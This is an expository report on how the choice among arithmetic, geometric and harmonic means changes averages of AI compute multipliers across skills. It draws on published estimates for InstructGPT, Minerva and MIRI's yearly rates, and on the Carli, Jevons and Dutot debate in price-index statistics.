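# Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for averaging compute multipliers

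## Compute multipliers and the three means

A compute multiplier compares a new method of training an AI model with an old one. It is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new method on a given skill. If the multiplier is 2, the old method needs twice as much compute to reach the same score. The new method brings no gain if the multiplier is 1. Many researchers call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain.

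A method has one multiplier for each skill, and these can differ greatly. For example, a method might cut the compute needed for arithmetic by a factor of 1,000 and do nothing for translation, giving multipliers of 1,000 and 1. Their average is about 500 with the arithmetic mean, 32 with the geometric mean and 2 with the harmonic mean. Statisticians who compile price indexes have long argued over a closely related choice.

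### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For a language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

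More compute usually raises performance, and researchers describe the relation with a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token. E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms are the errors that come from a finite model and a finite body of text. Extra compute allows a larger model (N) and more text (D), so both terms shrink, but slowly. With the constants used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), halving the distance between the loss and its floor takes about 90 times the compute when that compute is divided well between N and D. A modest improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large compute multiplier.

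This is usually but not always true, because the law describes loss, and scores on particular skills change less predictably. Some level off as models grow, and a few fall.

### Calculating a multiplier

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a quiz of general knowledge are not the same achievement, so they converted every improvement into training compute. Their calculation has four steps:

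1. Take a model that used training compute C, without the technique, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model that used the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the technique raises the score as much as using five times the compute would, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Developers often express the same idea in money. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a compute multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million.

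The third step is the hardest because it requires a larger model that often does not exist. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two training budgets as a lower bound on the gain. When a paper had tested the model without the technique at three or more sizes, they could instead fit a curve and read C′ from it.

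In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained the models themselves, at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They fixed a level of performance, found the smallest budget at which each recipe reached it, and divided the old recipe's budget by the new one's.

A compute multiplier can measure how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one, as in the four steps, or how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid and point out that they agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f, such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The reduction factor at budget C is then f(C), while the four steps give f(C′), the value of the same function at a larger budget.

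For some methods the difference is large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an algorithm whose multiplier is 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 at 10²⁵. The difference is smaller for increasing a model's depth during training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured multiplier of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and projects 2.7 at 10²⁵.

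A multiplier also depends on the old method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of ever larger modern models whose multiplier grows by about 63% a year against an LSTM, an older type of network, but does not grow at all against a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each multiplier is therefore specific to a skill, a scale and an old method, and averaging across skills makes sense only if the scale and the old method are held fixed.

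### Effective compute

Most uses of a multiplier rely on effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines as the compute efficiency gain times the training compute. A laboratory that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, using methods three times as efficient as last year's, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, because last year's methods would have needed that many to reach the same result. On a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, better methods shift the whole curve left by a constant distance.

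Ho and colleagues estimated progress this way. They modeled "effective" parameters and "effective" data as growing exponentially with the year, put both into the scaling law, and fitted the result to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months.

All this assumes one gain for the whole model. Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 100 on one skill and 1 on another, and a laboratory trains with 10²⁵ operations. Its effective compute is 10²⁷ for the first skill and 10²⁵ for the second, and the definition does not determine a single figure between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, acknowledges that a single number does not really capture what a model can do and uses one mainly for simplicity.

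### Why the multiplier changes with the skill

A single system's compute multiplier can vary by task. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translator. According to Davidson and colleagues, it beat GPT-3, which had used 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its multiplier on those tests is above 20. On question answering, it beat a model with about 7 times its compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement despite having the translator, so its multiplier is 1.

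Compute multipliers vary between tasks partly because some improvements help only with certain tasks, as a calculator helps with sums. The benefits of training data can be just as uneven. Patel and Han tested models on mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes web text with code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than those trained on a plainer set of web pages. Patel and Han suspect that little of the specialised material helped with such questions, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different multipliers.

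The multiplier also depends on how much the old method would have gained from extra compute, which differs between skills. Suppose a technique adds ten points to each of two test scores. If a tenfold increase in compute also adds ten points on the first test, the multiplier there is 10. If a tenfold increase adds only five points on the second, the old method needs two such increases to match the technique, and the multiplier is 100, even though the technique added the same number of points on both tests. Davidson and colleagues caution that a high multiplier may reflect a skill that extra training compute does little to improve, more than the merit of the technique.

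They also warn against judging a whole model by its gain on one benchmark. A technique with a gain of 5 on a single test may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute, because many techniques help in a narrow domain while extra training compute tends to help nearly everywhere. Estimating how useful the technique is overall requires multipliers from several skills and a rule for combining them.

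### The three means

Let m₁, m₂, …, mₙ be a method's multipliers on n skills, all of them positive. The three means are:

- Arithmetic mean: AM = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: GM = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean: HM = n / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₙ)

The geometric mean is easier to compute by averaging the logarithms of the multipliers and then exponentiating the result. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the multipliers' reciprocals.

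For multipliers of 100 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 101/2 = 50.5. The geometric mean is the square root of 100, which is 10. The harmonic mean is 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98. The arithmetic mean is therefore more than 25 times the harmonic mean.

The order never changes. For any set of positive numbers,

HM ≤ GM ≤ AM,

and the three are equal only when all the numbers are equal. With two numbers a and b the proof is short. The square of √a − √b cannot be negative, so a + b is at least 2√(ab), and halving both sides puts the arithmetic mean at or above the geometric. For longer lists the same result follows from the shape of the logarithm, whose curve bends downward, so that the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. Applying the result to the reciprocals 1/m gives the other half, with the harmonic mean at the bottom. A method that helped every skill equally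 would leave nothing to argue about.

The means also differ in how sensitive they are to each multiplier. With the same multipliers of 100 and 1, doubling the larger to 200 raises the arithmetic mean from 50.5 to 100.5, but the harmonic mean only from 1.98 to 1.99. Doubling the smaller to 2 instead raises the arithmetic mean only to 51, but almost doubles the harmonic mean, to 3.92. The geometric mean rises from 10 to 14.1 in both cases, because it depends only on the proportional change, not on which multiplier changed.

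### Multipliers turned into costs

A skill's cost relative is its new compute requirement divided by its old one, which is the reciprocal of its multiplier. A skill with a multiplier of 100 has a cost relative of 0.01, and a skill with no gain has a cost relative of 1. For a single skill, the two forms carry the same information, and researchers use both. Davidson and colleagues report multipliers, while Ho and colleagues report that the compute needed has halved, which is a cost relative of 0.5.

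With several skills, averaging the multipliers gives a different result from averaging the cost relatives. The arithmetic mean of the multipliers 100 and 1 is 50.5. The corresponding cost relatives are 0.01 and 1, and their arithmetic mean is 0.505, which suggests that the average cost has fallen by about half. Converting 0.505 back into a multiplier gives 1.98, the harmonic mean of 100 and 1.

| Mean | Of the multipliers 100 and 1 | Of the cost relatives 0.01 and 1 | Cost figure turned back into a multiplier |
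|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50.5 | 0.505 | 1.98 |
| Geometric | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmonic | 1.98 | 0.0198 | 50.5 |

Two analysts could thus take a plain average of the same measurements and publish figures of 50.5 and 1.98, without either making an arithmetic error. The first averages the gains, while the second averages the relative compute required and inverts the result. The geometric mean avoids this problem because inverting a number only changes the sign of its logarithm, so inverting before averaging gives the same result as inverting after.

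The means in the table also correspond to formulas from price statistics. A price relative is an item's new price divided by its old price, and the Carli formula is the arithmetic mean of price relatives. If compute cost is treated as the price, the Carli formula gives 0.505 here, and its reciprocal is the *harmonic* mean of the multipliers. An argument about the Carli formula therefore applies to the harmonic mean of the multipliers, not their arithmetic mean. The Jevons formula is the geometric mean of price relatives, and its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the multipliers.

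The choice of mean matters outside statistics because forecasts of AI progress use single figures for efficiency. Epoch AI describes models of a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement. These models assume a gain of 3 times a year; the author now thinks 10 is closer, and expects the change to raise a key parameter of the models several-fold. Such figures can depend heavily on how the data are summarised. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about 60 from its data, or 16 from the median of the same slopes. The choice also affects regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, argues that governments that restrict training above a compute threshold must lower the threshold as methods improve. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁵ operations and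 a new method had multipliers of 100 and 1. Dividing by the arithmetic mean would lower the threshold to about 2 × 10²³, the geometric mean to 10²⁴, and the harmonic mean to about 5 × 10²⁴.

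## What each mean gives on published multipliers

Published multipliers for a single method can differ by much more than a factor of 100. Davidson and colleagues give a separate gain for each kind of test and do not average them, so the means of their figures below are this report's own calculations.

Two of their rules affect any such average. When a test allowed several comparisons between a small model with the technique and a larger one without it, they usually kept the comparison with the highest multiplier. This is sensible when each comparison gives only a lower bound, since the highest bound is the tightest. But it also favours the model size at which the technique did best. They also left out tests they thought unrepresentative of the real gain.

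### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it a little further) on about 13,000 demonstrations by people. People then compared several of the model's responses, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards responses that the second model rated highly. These steps took about 0.3% as much compute as the original training.

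The gains fall into three groups:

- Instruction following: above 3,900.
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and CNN/DM and TLDR, which test its summaries: above 130 on each.
- Many other language tests: little or no gain, so a multiplier of about 1.

The figure of 130 comes from a direct comparison in which an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better on those three tests than the GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the larger model used about 130 times as much.

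Davidson and colleagues got the figure of 3,900 by multiplying 30 by 130. Both numbers come from a score of how often human judges preferred a model's responses to those of a baseline model. Fine-tuning improved this score over a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and reinforcement learning then improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase did. Checking the result would require a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters (3,900 times 1.3 billion), and the comparison did not include one that large. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure "overly optimistic", because the reinforcement learning trained the model to win human preference. A footnote to the same passage gives a conflicting product, 4 × 130 = 520.

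An average also needs the number of tests with no gain, and the paper has only "many". Suppose there were six, purely for illustration. That makes ten tests in all, with these means:

| Multipliers | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900, three of 130, six of 1 | 430 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| The same with 520 in place of 3,900 | 92 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| The same without instruction following | 44 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

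In the first row, the arithmetic mean is about 260 times the harmonic mean. The ten multipliers add up to 4,296, of which 3,900 comes from instruction following. For the geometric mean, the base-10 logarithms are 3.59 for instruction following, 2.11 for each of the next three tests and 0 for the other six. They add up to 9.93, and dividing by ten gives 0.993, so the geometric mean is about 9.8. For the harmonic mean, the six tests without a gain add 6 to the sum of reciprocals, and the other four add only 0.023. The harmonic mean is therefore close to 10/6, the number of tests divided by the number without a gain.

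Leaving out instruction following, the most doubtful multiplier, cuts the arithmetic mean by about 90%, the geometric mean by about 50% and the harmonic mean by about 10%.

The invented count of six matters too. Here are the means with other numbers of no-gain tests, keeping the four tests that improved:

| Tests with no gain | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,073 | 304 | 171 |
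| 1 | 858 | 97 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 430 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 180 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Adding one test with no gain lowers the harmonic mean from 171 to 4.9, and adding more makes little difference. The geometric mean keeps falling as more are added, and is under 3 with 20 of them. The arithmetic mean also falls, but more slowly. A laboratory could get a high figure from any of the three means by leaving out tests on which its method gave no gain.

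### Minerva

Minerva is Google's PaLM language model fine-tuned on scientific papers. The Minerva team built a collection of papers that kept the many mathematical symbols ordinary text cleaning strips out. The fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as PaLM's original training. The team also tried majority voting, in which the model produces many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer.

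Davidson and colleagues estimated multipliers on four tests: MATH (competition problems), OCWCourses (university science problems), GSM8k (school word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics).

| | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |
| Arithmetic mean | 444 | 300,600 |
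| Geometric mean | 41 | 675 |
| Harmonic mean | 9.6 | 16 |

With majority voting, the arithmetic mean is nearly 19,000 times the harmonic mean, although both describe the same model on the same four tests. The means also disagree about how much majority voting adds to fine-tuning. By the arithmetic mean it multiplies the gain by about 680, by the geometric mean 16 and by the harmonic mean 1.7. (It also makes the model far more expensive to run, by a factor of more than 64 on the two mathematics tests, and a training-compute multiplier leaves that cost out.)

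The largest multipliers come from a fitted line. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a test score rises by a fixed number of points, b, each time training compute rises tenfold. If a technique adds g points, its multiplier is then

10^(g/b).

The paper uses the same method for LATS, a program that lets a language model try many sequences of actions before choosing one. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on a question-answering test and used an estimated ten times as much training compute. LATS added 39 points over an earlier program of the same kind, so its multiplier is 10^(39/15), or about 400. The gain in points is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the multiplier. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had been 13 points apart instead of 15, the multiplier for LATS would have been 1,000.

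Davidson and colleagues think that some of the Minerva multipliers are implausibly high and that the straight line probably fits badly. On MATH and OCWCourses, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had used about 67 times the compute, so the scores themselves support a multiplier of at least 67 for fine-tuning on both. Replacing 1,700 with 67 lowers the arithmetic mean from 444 to 36, the geometric mean from 41 to 18, and the harmonic mean from 9.6 to 9.3.

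The choice of mean sometimes matters less. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate of the gain from it, using models of 52 and 175 billion parameters on eight tests. Seven of the multipliers lie between 1.2 and 2, and their arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.50, 1.48 and 1.46. The eighth, from a set of algebra problems called Aqua, is 0.05. They call it meaningless because, without the prompting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Including it would cut the harmonic mean to 0.32 but the arithmetic mean only to 1.3.

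There is a simple formula for how far apart the means lie. If the natural logarithms of the multipliers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

AM / HM = e^(σ²).

For the seven chain-of-thought tests, σ is about 0.16, and the formula gives a ratio of 1.03, which agrees with the figures above. If multipliers typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of 10, σ is 2.3 and the ratio is about 200. With a spread that wide, four or ten multipliers are too few for the formula to be accurate, but it explains why the ratio grows so quickly as the spread widens.

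### Yearly rates of progress

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked a slightly different question. Once some model has reached a given level of capability, how quickly does the training compute needed for that level fall? The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. It takes estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. The method is as follows:

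1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30.
2. Go through the models that reached it in order of release, keeping each one that used less training compute than all the models before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.
4. Convert the slope into a yearly multiplier. A slope of one order of magnitude a year is a multiplier of 10.

MIRI repeated this for every fifth point on the index from 5 to 65. Only one of the two models that had reached 65 met the condition in step 2, so MIRI could not fit a line there, which left twelve rates. The last column shows the weight MIRI gave each rate in its main average.

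| Index score | Yearly multiplier | Models on the line | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.7 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | 10.9 | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 210 | 7 | 9 |
| 30 | 16.6 | 5 | 8 |
| 35 | 25.9 | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | 16.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 45 | 29,985 | 6 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 11.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 2 | 0 |

These are rates for levels of capability, not for skills. The index averages across skills by taking the arithmetic mean of the ten benchmark scores before anyone calculates a multiplier. A method that greatly helped with mathematics and did nothing for coding would appear only as a moderate rise in the index. The twelve rates also overlap, because GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so four of the lines start from it.

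MIRI reports three plain averages of the twelve rates. The multipliers average 2,532. Their logarithms average 1.48, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 30. Their reciprocals, the shares of the original compute still needed a year later, average 0.099, which corresponds to a harmonic mean of 10. This report adds the conversions to 30 and 10. The median is 16. The rate at a score of 45 accounts for almost 99% of the arithmetic mean, which would be about 36 without it.

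The headline is a range of 16 to 60, and neither end is one of the three plain averages. The upper figure is a weighted geometric mean. MIRI chose the weights by judgement, giving more to levels where many models had set the trend and none to levels of 50 and above. The zero weights remove three rates, all below the median, so the geometric mean rises from 30 to 57, which MIRI rounds to 60. The lower figure is the unweighted median, which includes the highest levels. With MIRI's weights, the arithmetic mean would be 3,571 and the harmonic mean about 20.

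Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, and the headline uses those marked "confident" or "likely". MIRI also ran the analysis with stricter and looser selections. The geometric and harmonic means in this table are again conversions from its averages:

| Compute estimates used | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Median | Weighted geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,650 | 20 | 5.3 | 13 | 47 |
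| Confident or likely | 2,532 | 30 | 10 | 16 | 57 |
| All | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 34,000 | 30 | 70 | 55 |

The last row includes absurd rates, one of them above 10¹⁶ a year, from lines through three models released within about two months. These rates raise even the geometric mean a thousandfold. The weighted version hardly changes, because the absurd rates are at levels with zero weight. On these data, giving some levels zero weight does more to keep the answer sensible than using logarithms does.

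MIRI's own forecast for the following year is a multiplier of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. The geometric mean of those limits is 20, while their arithmetic mean is 101. Davidson and colleagues were unsure how much compute had gone into ChatGPT, so they estimated it at 4 to 24 times that of a smaller model called Orca and also took the geometric mean, about 10. In both cases the geometric mean summarises uncertainty about one quantity rather than averaging gains across skills.

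### How other recent estimates combine benchmarks

Several other estimates measure the price of running a model instead of the compute for training it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, defines the underlying quantity as the minimum spending needed for a model to reach a fixed score. This quantity has no finite value if the model cannot reach the score.

The price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assume in *The Price of Progress* that a model's size is roughly proportional to the compute for running it and to the square root of the compute for training it. On that assumption, a 16-fold fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score would cut the compute for running the model only fourfold. Prices also depend on chip costs and competition between sellers. A 13-fold fall in price is therefore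 not evidence of a compute multiplier of 13.

Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, so that a model that reasons at great length counts as more expensive. For each benchmark separately, they then fitted

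log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × (time).

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price at a fixed score. The method pools many models within each benchmark in a single regression on logarithms, which is similar to taking a geometric mean. It does not average across benchmarks. The three yearly factors are 5.3, 11.7 and 4.7, which the paper loosely describes as "5× to 10×". The software figure is based on 13 data points and has a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, so it is compatible with no fall.

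These factors apply to models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. With every model included, the factors drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. The score level affects them even more. On GPQA-Diamond, the price for the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

Epoch AI's latest figure is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results but gives no formula for combining the five benchmarks. It gives separate rates of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, which are enough to show how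 much the formula could matter.

The table below applies the three means to these published rates. It also includes an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the performance level, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions. All the means are new calculations.

| Rates | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
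|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues: 5.3, 11.7, 4.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Roodman and Bye: 7, 10, 16, 19 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate: 9, 40, 900 | 316 | 69 | 22 |

The choice of mean hardly matters for the two newer studies, because each study's rates differ by a factor of less than three. Whatever formula produced the figure of 13, another of the three means would probably have given a similar result. The choice matters more for the earlier estimate. Its row uses only the two extremes and one rate between them, so the means are not good estimates, but they differ enough to show that a single figure would have meant little. Epoch AI gave the range instead.

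Roodman and Bye's rates vary more with time than with the subject of the benchmark. When a level of performance is new, its price falls by 66% a quarter, and two years later by 32%. They describe the later fall as half as fast, which is right for the percentages, but in logarithms it is about a third as fast. As yearly multipliers the two rates are 75 and 4.7, a sixteenfold difference. The figure of 13 is therefore an average over new and old levels of performance as well as over benchmarks. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the figure without this detail. His one example is a science score whose price fell 725-fold in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, close to the rate for new levels and far above the average.

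Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combines the benchmarks before looking at prices, as MIRI does. Zhu's statistical model turns 4,605 benchmark scores into one estimate of quality for each AI model. A regression then tracks the logarithm of posted prices at constant quality. The resulting index fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of only about 2.1. Part of the gap from 13 probably comes from the sample, since Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a score and Zhu uses prices from across the market. Zhu also tried the method that statistical agencies use for software, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. That method misses the gains from switching to a newer model, so it shows prices falling by 0.10 log points a year, a factor of 1.1.

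Zhu then removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, but the yearly change in the index moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6. By comparison, the largest of the three means of Gundlach and colleagues' rates is 1.2 times the smallest.

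## The dispute over Carli, Jevons and Dutot in price statistics

Statisticians who compile price indexes have to average ratios without weights every month. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces Britain's indexes, can estimate how much households spend on apples, but not how they divide that spending between royal gala, braeburn and red delicious. An elementary index combines the price changes of the varieties when nobody knows what people spent on each. The ONS then combines the elementary indexes for apples, bread, shirts and so on, weighting them by household spending, to calculate inflation. It collects about 120,000 prices a month, and Courtney (2016), in *Consumer Price Indices in the UK*, points out that asking shops for the quantities sold as well would be an impossible burden on them.

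A researcher averaging compute multipliers is in a similar position, because there is usually no agreed measure of how much each skill matters. Price statisticians have long argued about this situation and have worked out in detail how each mean can go wrong.

### The three formulas

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the old prices of n items and b₁, …, bₙ their new prices. The price relatives are then b₁/a₁, …, bₙ/aₙ, and the three main elementary indexes are:

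- Dutot = (b₁ + … + bₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)
- Carli = (b₁/a₁ + … + bₙ/aₙ) / n
- Jevons = (b₁/a₁ × … × bₙ/aₙ)^(1/n)

The French economist Charles Dutot published his formula in 1738, and the Italian economist Gian-Rinaldo Carli published his in 1764. The English economist William Stanley Jevons's formula dates from the 1860s. *Elementary Indexes* (Diewert, 2020) cites a paper of 1865 for it.

Courtney compares the Carli, Jevons and Dutot indices using two dining tables, a cheap one from IKEA and an expensive one from Heal's. If the first stays at £100 while the second doubles from £900 to £1,800, the Dutot index is 1,900/1,000 = 1.9, the Carli index is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and the Jevons index is √2, or about 1.41. The expensive table dominates the Dutot index because that index weights each item's price ratio by the item's old price. Carli and Jevons give the two tables equal weight.

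Applied to compute, the Dutot formula divides the total compute the new method needs for all the skills by the total the old method needed. It therefore gives the most weight to the skills that needed the most compute under the old method.

### The tests

One way to choose between formulas is to list the properties that a sensible index should have and check which formula has them. Diewert lists twelve such tests, and Levell (2014), in *Is the Carli index flawed?*, lists fourteen. Most are undemanding. For example, the index should equal 1 if no price has changed, and it should double if every new price doubles. All the usual formulas pass these. Three others separate them:

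- Time reversal: the index from old to new, multiplied by the index from new to old, should equal 1. If prices doubled in one direction, they halved in the other.
- Circularity: the index from January to February, multiplied by the index from February to March, should equal the index from January to March.
- Independence of units, or commensurability: measuring an item in a different unit should not change the index.

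| Formula | Time reversal | Circularity | Independence of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutot | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Carli | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Jevons | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harmonic mean of price relatives | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Levell uses gloves to illustrate a flaw in the Dutot formula, which is that its result depends on the units in which goods are priced. Suppose a hat stays at £10 and a single glove rises from £5 to £10. The Dutot index is 20/15, or 1.33. If the statistician prices gloves by the pair, they rise from £10 to £20 and the index becomes 30/20, or 1.5, even though gloves double in price in both cases.

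The Carli formula always fails time reversal in the same direction. Going forwards, it gives the arithmetic mean of the price relatives. Going backwards, every relative turns into its reciprocal, and the average of the reciprocals is 1 divided by the harmonic mean. The product of the two indexes is therefore

AM / HM,

which is above 1 unless every price has changed in the same proportion. The harmonic mean fails by the same factor in the opposite direction.

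This is also the ratio of the highest to the lowest average of compute multipliers. The two analysts who got 50.5 and 1.98 from multipliers of 100 and 1 were in effect using the Carli formula in opposite directions. For Minerva with majority voting, the Carli index for the round trip would be nearly 19,000.

The American economist Irving Fisher condemned the Carli formula for this in 1922. He argued that any reason for measuring in one direction is an equally good reason for measuring in the other. Diewert finds the argument persuasive and says statisticians should use neither the Carli formula nor the harmonic mean.

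Some writers give the tests less weight. Wolfgang Eichhorn and Joachim Voeller, who put many of them into mathematical form, did not count time reversal or circularity among the indisputable ones. Levell adds that the higher stages of Britain's indexes also fail time reversal, so replacing Carli would reduce the problem but not remove it. Courtney objects that statisticians disagree about which tests belong on the list and tend to leave out those that their preferred formula fails. For instance, the Jevons index falls to zero if a single item becomes free, such as when one council abolishes its parking charges. Levell and Diewert apply their tests only to positive prices, so this failure does not appear in their results.

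### Chain drift

The best-known objection to Carli concerns prices that change and then return to their original levels. Suppose one price doubles and another halves, and then both go back.

| | First step | Second step | Steps multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price relatives | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Carli | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
| Jevons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

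Both prices are back at their starting point, but the Carli index has risen by 56%. After ten such round trips it would be about 87 times its original value. The steps of a Dutot index depend on the price levels, but their product is always 1 when prices return to where they started. ONS (2018) gives a milder example, in which one product goes from £10 to £12.50 and back, another goes from £20 to £10 and back, and the chained Carli index rises by 23%.

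Chain drift is the difference between an index built by multiplying period-to-period indexes together and a direct index, which compares the last period with the first. A direct Carli index is exactly 1 in both examples.

Drift can also go the other way. Courtney cites a 1983 paper by the statistician Bohdan Szulc, who found that a chained index ends up above the direct one when prices bounce up and down, and below it when prices keep moving in the same direction. The second pattern is probably more common for compute, because new methods seldom increase the compute a skill needs. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for arithmetic tenfold each year for three years and do nothing for translation. The yearly multipliers are 10 and 1, and over the whole period they are 1,000 and 1.

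| Mean of the multipliers | Three yearly means multiplied together | Mean over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 166 | 500.5 |
| Geometric | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Harmonic | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Compounding a yearly average gives a different answer from comparing the newest method with the oldest, unless both calculations use the geometric mean. With the harmonic mean, compounding triples the estimate.

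Prices have more chances to bounce when an index is chained more often. Diewert recommends chaining only where prices follow fairly smooth trends. The problem has become more pressing now that agencies can get scanner data, the records of sales at shop tills. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, name chain drift as one of the two main problems with such data.

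### The Carruthers-Sellwood-Ward-Dalén compromise

Fisher also had a general cure for formulas that fail time reversal. Calculate the index forwards, calculate it backwards and invert the result, and take the geometric mean of the two. Inverting the backward Carli index gives the harmonic mean of the price relatives, so the cure produces

√(Carli × harmonic).

This formula was number 101 in Fisher's 1922 catalogue. Carruthers, Sellwood and Ward proposed it again in 1980, as did Dalén in 1992, and it is now named after the four of them. Sweden used it for a time in its consumer price index.

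The compromise passes time reversal because the upward error of one part cancels the downward error of the other, but it fails circularity. With only two items, it always equals the Jevons index. For example, for relatives of 2 and 0.5, it is √(1.25 × 0.8) = 1. With more items the two can differ, but Diewert expects them to be very close on price data and treats either as acceptable.

That does not hold for compute multipliers. For the four multipliers of Minerva with majority voting, the compromise is about 2,200 and the geometric mean is 675, so a researcher who wants time reversal still has to choose between them.

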